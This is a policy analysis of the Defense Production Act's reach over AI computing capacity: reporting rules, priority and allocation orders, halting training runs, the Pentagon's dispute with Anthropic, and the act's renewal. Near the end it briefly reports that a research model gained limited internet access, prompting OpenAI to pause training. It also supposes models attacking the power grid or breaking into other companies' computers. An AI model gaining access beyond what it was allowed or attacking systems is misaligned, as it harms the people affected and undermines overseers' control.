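For rented computing, Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The cloud companies would also have to collect similar reports from foreign firms that resold their services. These measures did not cover American customers. In *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that they addressed a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks.

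### From one survey to quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a one-time mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* explains that, under the bureau's existing rules, nobody had to report anything until the bureau issued a survey.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make reporting automatic. Its proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), set out this procedure:

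1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do so within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row, and could then stop.

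The bureau raised the network threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all of a cluster's machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

The rule required the bureau to ask about training, weights, red-team tests, and other matters of safety or national security. It did not specifically mention the location or capacity of clusters, although Biden's order had required owners to report both. The bureau could have asked about them too, but the rule was better suited to overseeing models than to finding computing capacity.

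### How companies responded

Most industry objections were about details. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions (CCIA (2024)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* recommended annual reports. SIIA (2024), a software trade group, supported the order's aims but had concerns about quarterly reporting.

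The bureau estimated that 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each. CCIA called this a vast underestimate. Even at ten times the bureau's estimate, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees, a small cost for a business that can afford 100,000 accelerators.

The trade group CCIA had a stronger case on security. The bureau wanted companies to submit their notices by email, and their later answers would describe how they protected their model weights and what dangerous abilities the models had. CCIA asked for a safer way to submit the information, limits on how much the bureau collected, and an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests.

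In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) reports that the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to answer and better data security. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Both companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, but they could choose what to share and when.

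Groups concerned about the risks of AI wanted the rule to go further. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) recommended extra reports after any significant, unexpected event and a reporting schedule based on how long large training runs usually last. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware and a confidential way for AI companies' employees to report concerns.

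### The argument over stretching the act

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called on the bureau to withdraw the rule, calling it an abuse of a Korean War law. Bullock summarises the group as arguing that the act is for emergencies and should not serve purposes with no direct connection to defense production. Several prominent Republicans made similar criticisms of Biden's order, and Rozenshtein notes that some called it "overreach".

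Unease about using section 705 in peacetime long predates the AI rule. In 1992, just after signing a bill renewing the act, President George H. W. Bush said that collecting industrial data this way would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

The bureau defended the rule by linking AI to defense production. Manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software. The bureau argued that the government therefore needed to know which American companies could build advanced models, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It also wanted to know about any dangerous capabilities the models had, so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

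Bullock adds that nothing in the act limits section 705 to single surveys or to military production. Presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes other than military production, including supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–01 energy crisis. The bureau had already assessed the AI industry in 1994. But Bullock acknowledges that continuous, indefinite reporting was new.

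The wording of section 705 favours the bureau, though more clearly for some reports than for others. A count of computing clusters resembles an ordinary industrial base survey, because it measures how much capacity the country has. Red-team results are less connected to industrial capacity. The act also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, which is harder to do for quarterly questions that can change indefinitely. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have removed most of the doubt about the bureau's authority.

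### Revocation, and the rules in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had made the rule final. This ended the instruction to collect reports, but Commerce still has the power to collect them under section 705, which President Obama delegated to it in a 2012 order. The bureau cited that delegation in its proposed rule. It could therefore send AI companies another mandatory survey without a new executive order, provided Congress keeps extending the act.

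As of early December 2026, no federal law or regulation specifically requires companies to report large training runs or computing clusters. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly bars any requirement for a licence or advance approval, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

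The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the government could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered models too narrowly. Officials choose those models by testing their cyber capabilities, not by measuring how much computing went into them. The government can learn from the reviews what a nearly finished model can do, but the reviews are not designed to show who owns accelerators or how much capacity is available.

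California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but not to provide an inventory of their computing clusters.

The DPA reform bill before Congress would raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would also bar the President from using the data-collection power to obtain sensitive personal information. A new subcommittee would consider how AI, semiconductors and other emerging technologies affect national defense. The bill would not create an ongoing duty to report on computing clusters.

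### How the AI reports differed from the chip request

| | Chip data request, 2021 | AI survey and proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with a threat to use the DPA | Mandatory survey, with mandatory quarterly reports proposed |
| Companies | More than 150 responses | Up to 15 companies above the thresholds |
| Most sensitive data | Customers' names, orders and inventories | Red-team results and security measures for weights |
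| Foreign companies | Invited to reply | Generally outside the proposed rule |

The legal duty would have made it much harder for AI companies to leave out awkward answers, the way TSMC and Samsung left out their customers' names. Officials could also have followed up with 15 companies far more easily than with thousands of chip buyers.

A leak of the AI data could do more damage than a leak of chipmakers' trade secrets, because a thief who learned how a developer protected its model weights might be able to steal them. The act's criminal penalty for disclosure gives officials a reason to be careful, but it does not secure the computer that stores the data.

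The proposed rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. An American cloud company would have had to report a large cluster at its European branch, but a European company with an identical cluster there would not, even if it had bought all its accelerators from Nvidia. This limit would matter less than it did for chips in 2021, because American companies own much of the world's AI computing capacity.

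### What an official would need to know in an emergency

An official who wanted to find spare computing capacity or locate a dangerous training run would need to know who held accelerators, where they were, who was renting them and what was running on them. A periodic survey could supply the first two fairly well. Companies take months or years to build data centres and rarely move a large cluster, so a three-month-old list would still be mostly right.

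Reports limited to clusters above a size threshold would be incomplete. A company with ten clusters, each half the size of the threshold, would own five times the threshold capacity and report none of it. The Future of Life Institute's chip registry could fill this gap if it recorded all of a company's accelerators, though someone would have to update it whenever the chips changed owners.

A quarterly report could reliably identify a company that rents a whole cluster for several years, but a list of thousands of customers who rent accelerators by the hour would be out of date before an official read it. The proposed DPA rule did not specifically require cluster owners to name their customers, and the separate cloud rules would have covered only foreign customers.

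The accelerators' workload can change within minutes. The proposed rule would have given advance notice of large training runs planned months ahead, but it could miss one that a company decided on quickly. Suppose a company started a run on 16 April, the day after its quarterly notice was due. It would not have to report the run until 15 July. A 29-day run would have ended two months before then. Even if the bureau sent its questions that day, the company could wait until 14 August to answer, 120 days after the run began.

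Annual reports, which some trade groups wanted, would have made this delay much longer. MIRI's proposal for extra reports would shorten it, but only if the rules clearly defined which events a company had to report and how soon.

Commerce could also use section 705 during the emergency to make a one-off demand for the major cloud companies' detailed records of who is renting their machines. The companies may not know what each customer is computing, so officials might have to ask the customer too. If a company refused, officials would need a court order, which could take too long to get in an emergency.

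Officials would be able to make such a demand faster if they had a recent survey, because they would already know which companies to contact and how each one measured its capacity. Without a survey, they would first have to find out who owned the clusters, much as officials in 2020 had to find out who made gowns.

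## Could priority and allocation orders direct computing capacity?

Suppose officials know who owns the country's large clusters. In an emergency, they might want to put a government job first, reserve capacity for certain users, or stop a use they consider dangerous. Title I provides a different tool for each, and this table lists them in order of increasing legal doubt.

| Demand | Instrument | What a cloud operator would have to do | Main legal doubt |
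|---|---|---|---|
| Put a government job first | Priority-rated order | Give the government accelerators that other customers have leased | Small, if the operator already rents out accelerators |
| Reserve capacity | Set-aside or allotment | Hold accelerators for future rated orders, or limit how many go to one use | Very little precedent, and none for computing |
| Stop or limit a use | Directive | Shut down a training run or stop running a model | Whether a ban "allocates" anything |

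Commerce's regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order: set-asides, allotments and directives. Commerce would issue them once Homeland Security had certified the need.

### Putting a government job first

A rated order for rented accelerators would be fairly ordinary. Rozenshtein writes that agencies regularly use priority ratings to buy software and IT services, and considers this authority well established. A cloud operator could not reject the order by claiming that it doesn't supply the service, since renting out accelerators is its business.

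In a hypothetical case, an operator has 100,000 accelerators and has leased 95% of them to customers. Homeland Security places a DO-rated order to use 20,000 accelerators for 30 days to search for flaws in the software that runs power stations and hospitals.

| | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | 20,000 | 14.4 million |
| From free capacity | 5,000 | 3.6 million |
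| From other customers | 15,000 | 10.8 million |

The operator has to take back nearly 16% of the accelerators it has leased out. The harm may be smaller than that suggests, because customers do not always use everything they lease. If a tenth of the leased accelerators were idle, the operator could take those 9,500 first. It would then have to take only 5,500 that were in use, or about 4 million accelerator-hours.

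The operator could choose which customers lose capacity, because unrated orders have no ranking among themselves. It could take 16% from everyone, take all 15,000 accelerators from one large customer, or suspend 300 small companies with 50 each. A large customer training a model on 60,000 accelerators for 60 days would finish about a week late if it lost 15,000 of them for the first 30 days, provided the run could continue on fewer machines. A small company that lost all 50 would have no accelerators for a month unless it found some elsewhere.

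Some cloud companies train their own models and rent accelerators to rival developers. To fill a priority order, such a company could displace a competitor's training run instead of its own. The competitor could not recover damages, just as Horizon could not when Catalent gave up Horizon's Tepezza slots.

Existing rated contracts also limit what the operator can supply. If the Defense Department already had DO-rated leases on 85,000 of the accelerators, the operator would have only 15,000 left for Homeland Security. The operator would have to refuse the start date and offer a later one, unless the new order carried a DX rating.

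An order of this size would not let the government train one of the largest models. On chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of their maximum speed, 14.4 million accelerator-hours come to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold at which Biden wanted developers to report a training run. The order would be more useful for running existing models, but it covers only the machines, so if the government had no suitable model, it would have to get one from an AI company.

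### Reserving capacity for certain users

An agency can place a rated order only once it knows what it needs. Early in an emergency, officials may know only that hospitals, utilities or cyber defenders will soon need more computing. Commerce could then issue a set-aside, which requires a company to reserve capacity in anticipation of rated orders.

The government could also issue an allotment, which sets the maximum quantity of a resource that may go to a specific use. For example, it could let an operator with 100,000 accelerators use at most 60,000 of them to train new models, leaving the rest available to run services people already depend on.

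A set-aside of computing capacity is wasteful if the expected orders are slow to arrive, because unused accelerator time can't be stored, while masks keep for years. Leaving 20,000 reserved accelerators idle would lose 480,000 accelerator-hours a day, though in this example a quarter of those hours would have gone unused anyway.

Companies have fewer grounds for refusing an allocation order than a rated order. Commerce's allocation rules omit the usual grounds for refusing a rated order and require a company to comply as far as it can. This matters for AI because some developers keep whole clusters for their own use. A developer that had never rented out computing could probably use the own-use exemption to refuse a rated order, but not a set-aside (a type of allocation order).

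The wording of section 101 also helps the government. The President may allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and Commerce's definition of facilities includes buildings and services relating to their use. A data centre easily fits that definition. Commerce might also be able to reserve computing time without making the findings in section 101(b), because those refer only to materials.

Commerce's regulations are stricter than the statute. Under them, the department uses allocation only when priority ratings cannot meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. In the example, Commerce could obtain the 20,000 accelerators through a rated order, so it would have to explain why such an order was not enough.

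The larger difficulty is that the power is largely untested. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has documented how rarely presidents have used it since. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that language this broad is what "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

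The pandemic added two examples, FEMA's export rule and HHS's order requiring two companies to sell it imported masks. Both concerned goods that already existed, so a court considering an order reserving data-centre capacity would have little to rely on beyond the statute's wording and rationing rules from the 1950s.

### Stopping a training run or a model

A directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions. Commerce's regulations give the examples of stopping or reducing production of an item, prohibiting the use of particular services or facilities, and diverting them to another purpose. On its face, this language covers an order to shut down a training run or switch off a model.

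Commerce could send the directive to the developer or to the cloud operator whose machines the developer uses. The operator could cut off the machines without the developer's cooperation. The Energy Department, which has authority over electricity, could try to do the same by allocating power away from the data centre, but that would also stop the work of every other customer in the building.

A regulation cannot give Commerce more power than Congress did, and since 2024 federal courts have interpreted ambiguous statutes independently instead of deferring to agencies. The statute uses the verb "allocate", which ordinarily means dividing something among users. FEMA's export rule fits that meaning because it kept masks from foreign buyers so that Americans could have them. An order that halted a training run because the model was dangerous, and left the accelerators idle, would fit less well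 because nobody else would receive anything.

The government would reply that the President may allocate facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary to promote the national defense. "National defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure. If a model were attacking the power grid, taking away its accelerators would protect the grid. The argument would be stronger if officials gave the same accelerators to the people defending the grid, because the order would then divide a scarce resource between two uses.

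A company would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance that Congress has not clearly granted. Rozenshtein writes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, but that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly authorised some compulsion.

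How the doctrine applies would depend on the scope of the order. Halting one training run for three days during a cyberattack would be a limited use of an emergency power. An indefinite ban on all training above a certain number of operations would determine the future of an industry, and a court could reasonably expect Congress to have approved that explicitly. An order against a single developer would have a different weakness, because Commerce is supposed to share the burden fairly under its own rules.

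### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The Defense Department came close to testing Title I on an AI company in February 2026, though it wanted to remove restrictions on a model rather than impose them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The directive conflicted with limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that the Pentagon had accepted in its existing contract with Anthropic.

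Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and said he would invoke the DPA if the company did not agree by that Friday. Amodei had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

Rozenshtein inferred from news reports that Hegseth meant Title I, and considered this an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting requirements. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the act did not apply to AI at all, but it did not make every Title I demand on an AI company lawful.

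If the Pentagon used the priorities power, Anthropic could cite its regular terms of sale or deny that an unrestricted Claude was an existing product. The allocation power would strengthen the government's argument over terms, because the President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thought this wording arguably tilted the dispute towards the government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk".

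The Pentagon could have gone further and demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restraints it had learned in training. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument would have been that the act defines services to include developing a critical technology item.

Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases a magistrate judge refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts fill procedural gaps, whereas the DPA expressly gives the government power to compel. The government would therefore have had a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple.

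Forced retraining would also have raised a free speech question. If a developer's decisions about training are editorial choices, the government might be compelling it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A developer ordered to stop training could raise a similar objection, though the order would not require it to express anything.

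Bullock expected that Anthropic would comply with a formal order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. If a company responded this way to an order to halt a training run, the run would stop during the litigation, so the government could get a short pause even if a court later overturned the order.

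Hegseth may not have needed a strong legal case. Baker has observed that having a power can be enough for the government to get a result through consultation, and both Trump in 2020 and Raimondo in 2021 used the act this way. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

Anthropic did not give in to the threat, and no DPA order appears to have followed. The Pentagon instead designated the company a supply-chain risk. As Rozenshtein had pointed out in February, such a designation was hard to reconcile with the threat, because a DPA order would have implied that Anthropic's technology was essential to the national defense. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert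 Smith Freehills Kramer. A California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

Those cases did not settle what Title I allows. GM agreed in 2020, so no ruling was needed. Anthropic refused, but the Pentagon then used a different measure against the company.

### Is computing capacity more like masks or factory time?

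A cloud operator's accelerators are more like Catalent's vial-filling lines than 3M's masks, because the operator, like Catalent, sells time on expensive equipment that customers book in advance. When a rated order takes a slot, another customer loses it. The nearest equivalent to a stockpile is owning or leasing machines that do less urgent work until an emergency.

A data center operator can reassign its existing machines, a great advantage over ventilators, which had to be built. Saving one customer's work and loading another's should take hours or days, depending on how much the new user has to adapt its software and whether the work is secret.

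Displacement may also do less lasting harm. A developer can restart a training run from its last saved copy and lose little work, whereas patients who went without Tepezza got worse while they waited. However, many accelerators run live services, and a hospital that relied on such a service would lose it as soon as the operator reassigned the machines. The rating rules would not require the operator to check which of its customers' users had an alternative, just as they did not require Catalent to.

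Officials would deal with far fewer companies than they did for medical supplies. The White House could negotiate directly with the 15 or so companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security expected to report under its proposed AI rule. But a few very large companies can also resist more effectively than a clothing factory, as TSMC did in 2021.

Computing capacity, unlike masks, can be used from another country without being shipped. Customs officers could hold a pallet of respirators at a port, but a customer who loses accelerators in Virginia to a rated order can rent others in Europe over the internet, if any are free. This makes rated orders less disruptive for other customers, but it also weakens an order to stop training, because a developer could copy a half-trained model to a data centre abroad and continue there.

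Title I orders have no direct force abroad, though the US government could press an American cloud company over its foreign data centres, as it pressed 3M. A foreign company with its own accelerators could ignore the US government.

### Chips and electricity for new capacity

Title I cannot quickly increase the total supply of accelerators. Foreign foundries, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make most of the advanced ones. A rated order to Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States, could put the government ahead of other buyers for whatever Nvidia had to sell, but Nvidia could not pass an enforceable rating to a factory in Taiwan. The shortage of meltblown fabric was similar, except that American companies could expand fabric production within months.

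The government has more influence over electricity. In 2026 the Trump administration used Title III for energy projects, drawing on $1 billion that Congress had provided in July 2025. President Trump signed several determinations in April to justify using Title III. One covered natural gas, including its transmission, processing and storage. Another, on the electricity grid, declared transformers, transmission lines and conductors essential to the national defense.

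The awards so far, as listed in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), include:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants;
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland;
- up to $50 million to add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia;
- $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

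Data centres could benefit from some of these projects. If each accelerator, with its share of the server and cooling equipment, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, 290 megawatts would run about 200,000 of them, twice as many as the operator in the example has. But the transmission project will take two years and serves the utility's customers in general, and Title III funding for a power line doesn't by itself give any particular user a right to the electricity.

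In an emergency, the determination on the grid might matter more than the money. New data centres need the same transformers and conductors as everyone else. An agency seeking to put a priority rating on a transformer for a data centre could cite the President's determination as support, though it would still need a separate one for Title I.

Several of the October award announcements took place in or near the districts of Republicans facing elections. Grabow had already complained that presidents use the act to favour particular industries. Companies might reasonably suspect similar favouritism if officials began deciding which AI developers could keep their accelerators.

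### Could an order arrive in time?

The six-hour deadline for an emergency rated order applies only to the reply. A directive could take effect sooner, but officials would still have to certify the need, then write, sign and deliver the order. The fastest DPA action of the pandemic, the list of supplies covered by the hoarding ban, took two days.

AI companies can act much faster on their own systems. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

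Whether the government's delay matters depends on the danger. In one day, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its maximum completes about 3.5% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If officials feared what the finished model could do, a directive that took two days to prepare would probably still arrive in time. If a model were already breaking into other companies' computers, even six hours would be far too long.

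In the faster kind of emergency, the government would have to rely on the company's staff to notice the problem and stop the model. A directive could then require the company to keep it switched off. A directive could also apply to a developer that was able to halt a model but unwilling to do so. Officials could save time by agreeing on contacts and drafting orders beforehand, as GAO recommended in 2008 for other emergency supplies.

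The act's small fine would do little to hurry a reluctant company, and a court order could take days. The threat of prison and the damage to relations with the government would probably be stronger reasons to comply.

### Using a supply law to restrict AI

Even if courts allowed a directive to halt an AI system, the DPA would be an awkward law for the purpose. Congress wrote it to get goods to the government and to increase their production. It does not define a dangerous model, set a test a developer must pass before restarting a system, or require the officials in charge to know anything about AI safety.

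FEMA had a clearer task with its export rule because it could count the masks American hospitals needed, and it relaxed the rule as supplies improved. An official who had halted an AI model would need a different basis for deciding when the company could restart it. Allocation orders must have an end date, but the model might still be unsafe when the order expired.

Using the act this way could also make companies less willing to tell Commerce about problems if they expected the department to halt their work. The bureau's proposed AI rule would have asked for that kind of information.

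The act's strongest point is that it is already law. Rozenshtein argued during the Anthropic dispute that Congress itself should set the rules for military AI, and the same argument applies to restrictions on dangerous models. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none has become law.

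Their other provisions differ. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development and outlawing superintelligent systems and any with certain "precursor" traits.

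These bills would answer the objection that Congress has never clearly approved such a power, but not all of them would work in the kind of emergency OpenAI described. Approval before release does not by itself stop a company from using a model internally, and the model that led OpenAI to pause in September was still in research. Evaluators inside the company would be better placed to notice such a problem, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government might still have to try the DPA.

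### Will the act be in force?

Commerce can issue a new rated order or allocation order only while Title I is in force, and Congress has recently renewed it for a few months at a time:

- The main powers expired on 30 September 2025.
- A stopgap funding law signed on 12 November, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), included a renewal to 30 January 2026.
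- In December the annual defense authorization law moved the date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- President Trump signed another stopgap on 2 September 2026. Its section 2004 changed the expiry date in the U.S. Code to 11 December 2026, which is the date now in force.

The latest extension passed easily, as part of a law that the Senate approved by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). But because the act now expires on the same day as most government funding, a budget dispute could end its powers despite their broad support, as happened in the autumn of 2025, when the main powers lapsed for six weeks.

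Congress has only a few working days left before the deadline. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that senators expect another stopgap lasting until February or March, and that the White House has suggested 31 March. The last two stopgaps renewed the DPA, so the next one probably will too.

The DPA Modernization Act would end this uncertainty by extending the powers to 30 September 2031. Its supporters have looked for more than one way to pass it, and in June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a version drafted as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Earlier defense authorization laws renewed the Defense Production Act in 2018 and 2025.

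The bill's emergency condition would do little to prevent the use of Title I in an AI crisis, since a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation. If a model had helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, a public health emergency would also meet the condition.

The condition would matter more for preparation. Commerce could not use a set-aside to reserve accelerators before an emergency, and an agency might not be able to rate a standby contract with a cloud company. The government could still sign an ordinary contract for standby capacity. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would require agencies to develop a "consistent and unified" system for priorities and allocations, which could settle in advance how the rules apply to computing.

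If Congress let the act lapse on 11 December, Commerce could not issue a new rated order for accelerators or a directive to halt a model. AI companies might still be able to coordinate a pause in training through a voluntary agreement, since the provisions for such agreements are permanent, but FEMA's experience suggests that setting one up could take months.
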